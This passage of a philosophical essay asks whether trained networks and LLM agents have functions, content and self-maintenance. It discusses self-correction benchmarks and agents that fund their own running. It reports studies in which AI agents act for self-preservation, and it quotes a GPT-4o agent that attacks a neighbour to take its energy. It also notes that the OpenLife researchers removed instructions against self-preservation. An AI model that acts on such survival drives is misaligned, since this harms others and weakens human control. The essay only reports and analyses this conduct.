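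The difficulty is that hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but resisting erosion is not the function of their hardness. Garson first answered that selection takes place in a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting, and that one rock's erosion does not affect another's. Karen Neander replied with the example of a pile of rocks that do affect one another, because they grind together in the waves. Garson then required each member to interact with many others, and critics offered rockfalls and rock tumblers as counterexamples, since a rock in either can hit many others.

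Peter Schulte suggested that the members of a population must compete, meaning that one harms another's chances by doing what improves its own. Garson thinks this is nearly right but too broad, because an animal that fouls a pool while drinking harms the others without competing with them. Garson now defines a population as individuals of the same type that affect one another's prospects *by using some common resources*, which can make those resources harder or easier for the others to use. Rocks in a tumbler are not a population under this definition because they use no common resource.

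The attention heads in a network are individuals of the same type, and they may also share a common resource, the limited amount of error to correct. A head that corrects some of the error leaves less for the others. In the simplified example, each training step strengthened the head by 1 − *p*, the amount by which the prediction still fell short. If a second head could copy the same token, a training step would strengthen it by 0.5 if the first head had not yet developed, but by only about 0.03 if the first had already reached a strength of 3.4. Heads can also help each other, as the earlier head helps the copying head, and Garson's definition allows for cooperation.

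Uncorrected error may not be a resource in the way that water in a pool is. Retention is a bigger problem, because ordinary training changes the weights of a network's heads but usually doesn't keep some heads and discard others. An infant retains a way of crying by trying different cries and keeping the one that works. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, calculates which way to move each weight without having to try out both a network that copies and one that does not. This difference weakens the reply that training retains a head's tendency to copy rather than the head itself.

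This difference is real, but perhaps not decisive. With weight decay, tendencies that help reduce the loss last while the others fade, which is at least similar to differential retention.

Some later stages of training are closer to what Garson describes. Barandiaran and Almendros explain a method in which a model produces several chains of reasoning for the same problem, and training rewards each by how good it is compared with the rest. Here the model does try alternatives, and a better answer lowers the relative standing of the others. If answers succeeded because the head copied a number correctly, this stage could give copying a function. However, the head would usually have formed earlier, in ordinary training on text.

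Selection can also take place between whole models. A firm may train several models, which compete for the same computers, and keep the best one. People make this choice, but Garson accepts that deliberate selection can create functions. However, if all the models have copying heads, copying does not explain why the firm kept one model rather than another.

Brandon Conley thinks Garson should not have extended the theory beyond things that reproduce. Conley would explain the functions of connections in the brain by Millikan's second type of function, because an evolved mechanism produces the connections as a means of doing its own job. For a network, this account traces the head's function to the training program, which gets its own function from the people who wrote it. This account is simpler than Garson's and does not require gradient descent to be a kind of selection. But it makes the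 head's function depend on human purposes, whereas Garson's account might give the head a function that depends only on what happened in training.

On either route, the head keeps its function after training ends, because later events cannot change its history. The weights in the cupboard would therefore still include a head that is for copying, whereas on the organizational account they would not.

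| Theory | While training continues | After training | Can the head malfunction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal-role | Has a function once it can copy, relative to an explanation of how the model repeats text | Same | No, because a head that cannot copy does not have the function |
| Selected-effects, with the function derived from the training program's purpose | Has a function | Keeps it, even if nobody runs the model | Yes |
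| Generalized selected-effects (Garson) | Doubtful for ordinary gradient descent, more plausible when training compares rival answers | Keeps any function it gained in training | Yes, if it has a function |
| Organizational, applied to the network alone | Arguable, because copying helps to preserve the head, but only by a standard the developers chose | No function | Only during training, if at all |
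| Organizational, applied to the firm | No function of this kind until the model helps to support the firm | Has a function for the firm on the 2009 conditions, but probably not on the 2015 definition | Yes, by the standard of what keeps the firm going |

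## Whether a trained network's states have content, 2023 to 2026

Suppose that a language model is working through a problem and writes "3 + 4 = 6". The line is false, because readers know what the numerals mean. It is less clear whether anything inside the model was false as well. If a finished network's parts have no functions of their own, it may seem to follow that its states have no content of their own either, but this takes several steps:

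1. *A state has content of its own only if it could be false.* Nearly everyone in the debate accepts this, including Millikan, Dretske, Fodor and Bickhard.
2. *A state could be false only if it has a function that it can fail to perform.* Millikan, Dretske and Bickhard accept this. Fodor did not, because he explained error by how some causes of a state depend on others.
3. *The function has to be a contribution to a system that maintains itself.* Bickhard accepts this. Millikan and Garson think that a suitable history is enough.
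4. *Nothing in a trained network makes such a contribution once training has ended.* Barandiaran and Almendros accept this, as does Jaeger.
5. *So no state of a trained network has content of its own.*

The organizational account of function does not by itself lead to this conclusion. Mossio and colleagues defined what it is for a part of a living thing to have a function, and their definition does not mention content. Combined with the fourth premise, it implies only that a finished network's parts lack functions of that kind. One could accept this and still hold, with Fodor, that content does not depend on function, or hold that hearts get their functions from what they do now while representations get theirs from selection or learning. Ruling out both options requires the further premise that content depends on functions of the organizational kind. Bickhard holds this, since on his theory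 representation emerges from a particular kind of normative function.

A network may help maintain the firm that runs it. But any functions its parts get this way are functions for the firm, so they would not give the network content of its own.

### Content taken over from text

Words on a page are about things because people use them to talk about those things. Philosophers call this derived content, or derived intentionality, where "intentionality" means being about something. Barandiaran and Almendros think that language models have derived intentionality of a higher order. A model has what they call second-order derived intentionality because it is trained on text that already gets its content from the people who wrote it. They call it third-order when the model writes out its reasoning, because that text becomes part of its input and shapes what it writes next.

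This is a sensible fallback because it lets a model's sentences be true or false without implying that the model itself gets anything right or wrong. It also covers sentences that nobody has written before, since the words and the grammar already have meanings.

Derived content explains what happens inside the network less well. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), language models build internal representations, such as of the state of a board in a game, that help determine what they do next. Nobody uses these internal patterns as signs, and the people who wrote the training text did not know they would exist. If one of them represents an occupied square, it does not do so by convention, as a word would. Researchers may later interpret the pattern, but it was already affecting the model's moves before they looked. This does not show that the pattern has content of its own.

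Some who build on Bickhard's work reject the sharp division between original and derived content. Gregoromichelaki and Mills (2025), in *Process and Dynamics in AI and Language Use*, describe words as indicating opportunities for further action, which is close to Bickhard's idea of anticipation. They find it implausible that language models only simulate conceptual abilities, and they treat the intentionality of AI systems as a matter of degree that depends on what people use a system for, how much they intervene and what else is involved. One can therefore accept much of Bickhard's account of anticipation without accepting the conclusion about networks. But a graded view still needs an explanation of what makes an anticipation wrong, which self-maintenance was supposed to provide.

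### Do models notice their own mistakes?

Bickhard also requires that a system be able to discover, at least sometimes, that one of its own representations is false. Barandiaran and Almendros observe that chatbots can usually find errors in their earlier output when asked, but "never 'realize' their mistake unless prompted to do so". They take this as a sign that models have no standards of their own.

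Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested something close to this by putting the same mistake either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, then letting the model continue. A model that corrects the mistake in one place but not the other cannot be failing for lack of knowledge. If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the mistake is the user's and 28% of the time when it is the model's own, its "blind spot" is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 models that do not write out long reasoning before they answer, so Barandiaran and Almendros were largely right about models of that kind.

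Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The word is still a prompt, though it doesn't mention a mistake. Reasoning models, which learn in training to write long chains of reasoning, need less help. On school maths problems, one version of DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer 92% of the time when the mistake was its own and 89% of the time when it was the user's. The model it was built from had a blind spot of 69% on the same problems.

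Tsui traces the difference to training data. In several widely used sets of training examples, the typical example contains no words like "wait" or "hold on", whereas examples written by reasoning models often contain dozens. When Tsui trained a small model on 5,306 examples from reasoning models, almost none of them mathematical, its blind spot on the tests fell by 76%. The model seems to have learned a general habit of rechecking rather than merely imitating the look of self-correction.

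*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) separates self-corrections that follow an explicit error, such as a contradiction or a failed check, from those in which a model goes back over a step although no error has surfaced. Reasoning models consistently made the second kind, while ordinary language models rarely did. The count covers only cases that ended in a correct answer, so it does not show how often going back was justified.

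Some error detection never appears in the text. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted mistakes such as "3 + 4 = 6" into the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 models. On school maths problems, the models openly corrected themselves in fewer than 6% of cases. In 55% to 78% of cases, depending on the model, they left the mistake uncorrected and their reasoning reached a wrong conclusion, but their final answer was right. This also happened when the researchers hid the original question, so the models were not simply solving the problem again.

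Phan and colleagues then measured the average difference between the network's internal activity in these cases and its activity when the reasoning had been correct. Adding this difference to a model's activity made the model better at finding mistakes, and subtracting it made it worse at finding them. So the difference seems to play some part in detecting errors.

Inserted mistakes may be easier for a model to catch than its own. With no mistakes inserted, the smallest R1 model's reasoning reached a wrong conclusion on 17.5% of the school problems, and the final answer was right in only about one in nine of those cases. But these cases exclude any mistake the model had already corrected while reasoning.

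### Agents that act, predict and revise

Bickhard was mainly concerned with actions that do not turn out as anticipated. Arithmetic is at best a distant example of this, and AI agents are a closer one. These are language models connected to software that lets them click, type or run commands and then see the result. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in recordings of agents at work. In one recording, an agent searching for a flight clicked on the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA". At the next step it recognized the problem without being told that anything was wrong, and three steps later it reopened the airline's site to continue the search.

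Agents recovered without help from 54.8% of errors in tasks that used desktop programs and browsers, and from 32.8% in a separate set of web tasks. When they visibly recognized an error, they usually did so about one step after making it. On the first set of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%, and Anthropic has since released much stronger models. There were also signs of learning within a single run. After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of errors of other types. (Some types may just be easier to recover from.)

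Language models now sometimes notice their mistakes unprompted, although they still miss a great many. One could object that the new picture of the screen prompted the agent, but a frog that spits out a pebble also depends on its senses.

It is harder to show that agents anticipate outcomes in the way interactivism requires, because an agent can notice a bad result without having predicted a good one. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that learned to predict how a computer system would respond to an action. The training involved no tool use, yet the model then did better as an agent on all seven tests. Its success rate on command-line tasks, for example, rose from about 33% to 40%. The paper's explanation is that the model had learned to simulate the result of an action before taking it.

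Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this explanation in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* They gave a small model similar training in a simulated household, but trained one copy on the wrong outcomes, taken from other moments in the simulation, and rewarded another copy at random.

| Training | Correct predictions | Tasks completed at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
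| None | 45.8% | 11.5% |
| True outcomes | 57.0% | 37.3% |
| Wrong outcomes | 27.3% | 34.6% |
| Random rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% |

Learning the wrong outcomes made the model much worse at prediction but only slightly worse at the tasks. Without a list of permitted actions, the copy trained on wrong outcomes did better than the one trained on true outcomes. Most of the benefit of training seems to have come from other effects, such as considering more options and repeating the same steps less often. On Bickhard's theory, anticipations represent because they guide the choice of action, but the predictions this model could state seem to have guided its choices very little. Larger models may be different, but *Qwen-AgentWorld* does not settle this because it compared its trained model only with an untrained one.

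Agents can also ignore what they find. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, placed complete solutions where agents would find them. In over 90% of runs on one set of everyday digital tasks, agents saw a notice that a certain command would return the solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7% of runs. This is not quite a failure to detect an error, since the agents may not have expected anything that the notice contradicted. They might also have regarded using the solution as cheating. However, on command-line tasks, one model used the solution in 11% of runs when it reasoned briefly and 37% when it reasoned at length, so some of the neglect was probably due to inattention.

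### Is a mismatch an error if nothing is at stake?

An interactivist can accept all of these results and still deny that they show error for the system, because a mismatch is an error only if the two things were supposed to match. The agent that typed "SEA" into the wrong box went from one state to another, and perhaps only someone who cares about the flight can call this a mistake. On this view, a mismatch is an error for a system only if the system has something to lose. Barandiaran and Almendros argue similarly that a model lacks the concern for success that would make its operations purposeful.

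This is a good reason to think that an error requires a standard, but not that only self-maintenance can supply one. The standard might come from selection, training or whoever set the task. If the only objection to these alternatives is that nothing would then be at stake for the system, that objection just restates the premise that content requires self-maintenance.

The reply also weakens one of the arguments for interactivism. Bickhard presented system-detectable error as a test that rival theories fail. If a network can do everything the test requires and still not count as having content because it doesn't maintain itself, then whether it has content depends on self-maintenance, and the test adds little.

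A better argument, which also counted against functions during training, might be that developers chose the network's standard, whereas nobody decided that starving should be bad for a frog. But standards that other people chose can still apply to what someone does. A child who misuses a word is wrong by the conventions of a language that the child had no part in choosing. An interactivist could answer that the child already has needs of its own and that being understood helps to meet them, but that again assumes that standards must depend on needs.

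The requirement is also difficult to apply to people. Suppose a patient is completely paralysed, and nurses and machines will keep her alive whatever she thinks. She expects a visitor at noon, nobody comes, and she realizes she was wrong. Her survival did not depend on this expectation, or even on her ability to form expectations. If the ability counts because it used to help keep her alive, or because it would do so if she recovered, then whether she is in error now depends on her past or on circumstances she is not in. Bickhard's theory was meant to explain error by what a system is doing now.

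Barandiaran and Almendros suggest a better answer. They hold that a person is also a web of habits that sustains itself by being active, and that this web can give rise to norms beyond biological needs. The patient's way of thinking, rather than her life, may then be at stake. This seems plausible, but it makes her more like a network, whose tendencies also last or fade during training depending on the results of exercising them. The main difference would then be that the patient is still learning and the finished network is not, which is not a difference between living things and machines.

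### Learning as a source of content

In 2018 the philosopher Nicholas Shea proposed a theory that allows standards to have more than one source. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that, on this theory, what counts as success for a system depends on what stabilized its behaviour in the past. That can be natural selection, learning from feedback, or a contribution to the individual's persistence. A frog may catch flies because its ancestors left more offspring by catching them, because practice has improved its aim, or because the flies it has already eaten have kept it alive to catch more. Any of these can make catching a fly a success. On Shea's theory, an internal state has content if its relation to something in the world helps explain such successes.

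Shea therefore rejects the argument's third premise. Contributing to one's own persistence is one way to acquire a standard, but a network could also acquire one through learning and keep it after training. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* makes the related proposal that the function of a set of weights depends on its role in reducing the loss.

It also remains unclear what a network's states would be about. During pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in existing text. Suppose many websites repeat the myth that people swallow eight spiders a year in their sleep. A state that leads the model to write "eight" has then done what training stabilized it to do. Since success consists in matching the text, it is doubtful whether the state represents anything about spiders.

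According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière seem sympathetic to this doubt. But they suggest that some later training is meant to make models' answers fit the facts, which could give a model functions that involve the world. By that standard, "eight" is a failure. The case seems stronger for an agent whose training rewarded it for actually booking the flight or repairing the program.

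A history of this kind may not be enough by itself to give a state content. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that selection can determine what a state represents only in a system that already makes organized use of its states, so selection cannot explain how such use first arose. A trained network does seem to make organized use of its states, because later layers respond to what earlier layers produce and the output depends on the result, but it lacks an organization that maintains itself.

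### The duplicate lion and the trained network

A trained network has a past that shaped its states, but it does nothing to maintain itself. Bickhard's imaginary lion does maintain itself, even though it came together by accident a moment ago.

On Millikan's theory, the lion's states have no content, even when it stalks a zebra. The network's states may have content, if training is a kind of selection or if the network gets its functions from the training program. On Bickhard's theory, the lion's states have content and the network's do not. On Shea's theory, the lion's states have no content at first, because all three sources of success lie in the past, but they soon gain some as its actions keep it alive and it learns from them. The network's states can also have content on Shea's theory.

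*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) calls it "an arguably bad result" that a creature with no history of selection would have no content. Most people would probably agree that the lion sees the zebra, but many would hesitate to say anything similar of a network. Bickhard's theory fits both judgments, which is some evidence for it.

But the judgment about the lion may not depend on self-maintenance. The lion does exactly what an ordinary lion would do, and it is hard to see how its missing past could matter. The same reasoning applies to networks. Suppose a computer fills a disk with random numbers that happen to be the exact weights of a well-trained network. This accidental network would answer every question as the trained one does and catch the same mistakes. Yet on Millikan's and Shea's theories, the trained network's states could have content while the accidental network's states had none.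 Anyone who thinks the lion's past makes no difference to whether it sees the zebra should find this just as odd.

It is therefore awkward to credit the lion with content on these grounds and then rely on training to give a network content. If history does not matter, a network's states have content only if its present organization is enough. We cannot tell from the lion whether such an organization has to maintain itself, because the lion both maintains itself and uses its internal states to guide and correct what it does. Either could be why we think it sees the zebra.

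## Agents made to pay for their own running, 2025 to 2026

The accidental lion maintains itself and also acts to stay alive. Since 2025, researchers have made language-model agents depend on energy or money that they use up as they run, and some of these agents have acted to protect their own survival. That is not enough for self-maintenance in the organizational sense, which requires an agent's activity to produce and maintain the agent's own parts. Self-maintenance can also occur without any action to survive. A patient under general anaesthetic does nothing to stay alive, but the patient's body keeps renewing its blood and tissues.

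### Acting to survive

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, let language models control agents on a 30-by-30 grid. At each step, a program gave the model its agent's energy level and information about what was nearby, and the model chose an action. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1, and reaching a food source added 50. Agents could also give energy away or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The program removed any agent that ran out of energy. The prompt included these rules but no instruction to survive.

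In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. An agent that stood still would last about 20 steps, and killing its neighbour could at best double that. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini 2.5 models in 50%, while the other five models never attacked. One agent told its neighbour, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83.3% of trials.

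In another test, the agent received a prompt to fetch treasure within 20 steps. GPT-4o always complied when the route was safe, but only 33.3% of the time when it led through deadly poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time, even with the poison.

The results of the two-agent test are consistent with only six trials per condition, so 83.3% is five trials out of six. When Masumori and Ikegami added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o attacked in only one trial out of six, though Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked as often as before. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o's original aggression may therefore have reflected a real survival instinct rather than game-playing. But the agent had as much to lose with the sentence as without it, so the model may have been continuing two different kinds of story. Masumori and Ikegami themselves think models learn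 such behaviour from human writing, which often describes people trying to stay alive.

Even a real survival instinct would not be self-maintenance, because an agent's energy is a number that the program stores, and no part of the agent runs on it. The model can choose a move just as well with 1 unit left as with 300. When an agent starves, the program stops calling the model for that agent's moves, and the model doesn't change. An animal's food, by contrast, helps build and power the muscles and nerves it uses to find its next meal.

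### Six agents with a budget

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) report on six agents that operated on the internet instead of a simulated grid and needed money instead of stored energy. The agents ran for about twelve weeks, up to mid-June 2026. Two used a Claude model, two used Gemini, one used GPT and one used a smaller model on a local machine. Each call to the model cost money, and an agent that had spent its budget would count as dead. The agents could write, post online, run programs and take payments, and nobody assigned them tasks.

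A language model does not remember one session in the next, so each agent's continuity depends on stored text. Background programs break the agent's experiences into short statements and link them by meaning. The agent also has three files that it can rewrite:

- POLICY describes how the agent should act. A background process proposes a change when the same lesson comes up in several episodes, and the agent can adopt the change or ignore it.
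- SOUL and IDENTITY describe who the agent takes itself to be. Another process suggests edits based on patterns in the agent's memory.

The system puts these files into the prompt whenever the agent wakes, so what the agent writes in one session affects how it behaves in the next. Early on, the system woke one agent every five minutes, even at night. Each waking cost a few cents, and the agent spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent named itself sami and rewrote its SOUL file around a message to "the next self who wakes up". The researchers later let the agents set the interval themselves, which gave them some control over how fast they spent their money.

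No agent earned enough to keep itself running before its initial 600 dollars ran out. From 9 May, the researchers kept the agents running on 15 dollars a day. In mid-June a stranger paid 5 dollars for a book of essays that sami had compiled and put on sale. Masumori and colleagues say the agents earned little because they were much worse at finding problems worth solving than at solving problems given to them, and because websites often require a phone number or a test that the user is human.

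Masumori and colleagues do not claim that the agents achieved closure or autopoiesis. People created the agents' accounts, repaired failures and added tools during the run, often at the agents' request. The agents could find out that they were part of an experiment on artificial life, and sometimes discussed it.

The researchers had also changed the agents' instructions. The software they started from included instructions that an agent had no independent goals and must not pursue self-preservation. In late April they removed these instructions, described the agent as "artificial life, living in the real world", and relabelled the speakers in its records from assistant and user to self and other. The agents then became much more active when nobody had recently sent them a message. Masumori and colleagues accept that they cannot separate the effect of the new wording from any behaviour that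 emerged on its own.

### Text, weights, hardware and money

A stronger model might well earn enough to cover its running costs. On the organizational account, a part has a function only if it helps maintain a differentiated system that produces and maintains that part. Some parts of a self-funding agent might meet this requirement while others do not.

The text files come closest. POLICY channels what happens in a session and stays the same until the agent rewrites it, so it is plausibly a constraint. Events in the session enter the agent's memory, which leads to later versions of POLICY and SOUL. The files therefore help shape one another, and they do different jobs. But, like weights stored on a disk, they would last without this activity. One could still delete POLICY and see whether the agent rebuilt it from memory. Rebuilding it would be a real repair, although programs that people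 wrote would do much of the rebuilding.

The agents do nothing to produce or maintain the weights. Two of them run on the same Claude model, and its weights would stay the same if both agents stopped. Their fees help support the firm that provides the model, but that would at most give the weights a function for the firm.

A language model can, however, take part in making new weights. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to output a program that another language model had helped to write. The program collects text from the parent model, sets up a new network with random weights and trains it to match the parent's predictions. After training on about 2 billion tokens, which took about two days on a rented chip, the child could output the program almost perfectly, but on tests of knowledge and ability it beat random guessing by only about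 a third as much as its parent did. The parent reproduces in this way but does not maintain its own weights. An agent that regularly trained its own replacement and passed on its files would come closer to doing so, but if each copy lost this much ability, the agent would soon lose most of what it could do.

People also make and repair the hardware. Hintze considers the objection that a language model depends on machines it does not make, and replies that no organism builds itself from nothing either. People need amino acids that their bodies cannot make, and viruses rely on a host's machinery to copy themselves. Hintze also thinks language models "come close" to autopoiesis, because they write some of the code and data that people use to train and run language models.

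Organizational theorists accept that a system can depend on outside materials, as the body does when it builds amino acids into its own proteins. A rented computer is different because it arrives as a finished machine that channels every step of the agent's activity, and a system with closure has to produce such channels itself. The comparison with viruses works better for Hintze's own question of whether language models can evolve as living things do. It doesn't establish self-maintenance, since *A Matter of Time* argues that viruses are not autonomous on their own, because they do not regenerate everything they need to continue.

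Money gets used up, so it is more like oxygen than like an organ. The agent sami contributed slightly to its own continued running by selling a book, which goes some way toward the first condition. But the money only pays for others, both people and machines, to maintain the agent. People also buy what they need to live, but their own bodies still have to turn the food into tissue.

### Does a rule about death create a norm?

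*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) places at the strict end of the debate accounts that require a system's norms to come from its own conditions of existence. Not running out of energy seems to be such a condition. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, accept this even for simulated agents. They set three requirements: a continuing body, which may be simulated; communication that changes both sides; and an ability to continue that can fail and that depends partly on what the agent does. They judge that Masumori and Ikegami's agents meet all three, because acting uses up energy and an agent with none left dies.

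*The theoretical foundations of enaction* (Beer and Di Paolo, 2023) distinguishes between aspects of a system that its definition fixes from the outset and aspects that emerge and fall apart without upkeep. In the scarcity simulation, the program's definition fixes the agent's existence. The program removes agents that run out of energy, but if someone deleted that instruction, agents could go far below zero and carry on indefinitely. A starving animal dies without any such rule, because its parts stop working when they no longer get what they need from each other.

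Other people's rules can create norms of a kind. If a king executes everyone who fails to bow, bowing helps his subjects stay alive. But the subjects' bodies already keep them alive, and an execution would destroy those bodies. The simulated agent has no life of this sort apart from the rule that ends it.

The cutoff in OpenLife is somewhat less arbitrary, because running a model costs real money. But it still depended on a decision, and the researchers kept paying when the agents could not support themselves. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) agrees with Barandiaran and Almendros that language models have no standards of their own, and holds that they rely on external signals. A bank balance seems to be another external signal, unless something in the agent depends on it the way cells depend on blood.

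Some theorists doubt that organisms have such norms either. *Strange (mental) machines* (Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands, 2025) describes a view, close to Maturana and Varela's original one, on which observers read goals into blind mechanisms, even in simple organisms. If that view is right, neither bacteria nor the OpenLife agents have norms of their own.

### Self-maintenance inside a simulation

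None of this rules out a simulated thing that maintains itself. The Game of Life is a grid of squares that are each on or off. At each step, an on square stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and an off square turns on if exactly three are. A *glider* is a pattern of five on squares. At each step two turn off and two others turn on, and after four steps the same shape reappears one square away diagonally.

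The rules of the Game of Life do not mention gliders. A glider lasts only while its squares keep turning on the right neighbouring squares, and in a randomly filled grid the surroundings destroy almost every glider immediately. Beer (2020), in *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, reports that gliders satisfy one interpretation of the two conditions for autopoiesis, that a system produces the processes that produce it and that it makes its own boundary. A glider's boundary consists of squares that are off. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* sorts the events that can happen to a glider into those that destroy it and those that do not. This distinction is a very simple norm of survival that nobody had to write into the program.

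Whether something is simulated seems to be a separate question from whether it maintains itself. An OpenLife agent deals with real people and real money, but it stops when someone decides to stop paying for it, while the glider, which exists only in a simulation, ends because its own pattern breaks up.

A glider may be too easy a case, though. In *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020), Beer finds that a *block* also satisfies both conditions. A block is four squares that are on, arranged two by two, and it stays the same unless disturbed. Each square stays on because the other three are on, and if you turn one off, the others turn it back on at the next step, which resembles repair. But all four squares do the same job, so the block would fail the differentiation requirement that Mossio and colleagues used to exclude flames.

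*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) explains that, on Beer's definition, a pattern loses its identity when its closure is broken, even if it then recovers. A repaired block would then presumably be a new block. It would be strange to say the same of an animal that recovers from an injury. One alternative is to require only that the pattern could return to closure.

Stricter theorists think the material matters too. Beer follows Maturana and Varela in calling an autopoietic system living only if it operates in the physical world. Dorin (1996), in *Computer Based Life*, applied a similar test to computer programs and required autopoiesis in chemistry. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* goes further and says that autopoiesis itself requires a network to produce its components from raw matter. A glider doesn't produce its components, because the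 computer calculates every square at each step and would do so even if the grid were empty.

Theorists also disagree about whether closure comes in degrees. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* holds that a system is either closed or not, so nothing can be half autopoietic. *A Matter of Time*, which does not restrict closure to biological material, asks how different degrees and kinds of closure support different degrees and kinds of agency.

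OpenLife's agents help to rewrite their own files and do little else to maintain themselves, so it is useful to describe their closure in degrees. But an agent could become much better at rewriting its files without coming any closer to producing its weights or hardware, so it would be better to report closure separately for each layer than to give the agent a single score.

### What an artificial system would have to do

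To satisfy the strict account of closure, an artificial system would have to do the following:

1. It would have to produce the parts that channel its activity, and replace them as they wear out. For a system like today's agents, these would include the weights and the chips.
2. Its parts would have to do different jobs and depend on one another, so that losing one would eventually stop the production of others.
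3. It would have to keep working in order to keep existing. If it stopped, its parts would decay without anyone having to delete them or switch them off.
4. It would have to make its own repairs. If an experimenter damaged a part, the system would have to restore it or work around the damage without a technician's help.

These requirements concern function. To represent anything on Bickhard's theory, the system would also have to anticipate the results of its actions.

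The system could still take energy and raw materials from outside. People could also build the first one, at least if the account does not depend on history, since only the way the system kept itself going afterwards would matter. It might be an automated factory that made its own tools and chips, trained new weights as the old storage failed, and rebuilt whatever broke. An agent that only earned enough to pay its suppliers would not qualify, because the suppliers would still be producing its parts.

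The system would not have to be intelligent. The hypothetical cell whose enzyme, ribosomes and membrane maintain one another meets the four requirements if it can also repair damage. Suppose someone simulates such a cell in enough detail that it falls apart when its membrane fails, with no rule for when it dies. The simulated enzyme could have a function if closure does not depend on the material, but not if components have to come from raw matter, however closely the simulation matched a real cell.
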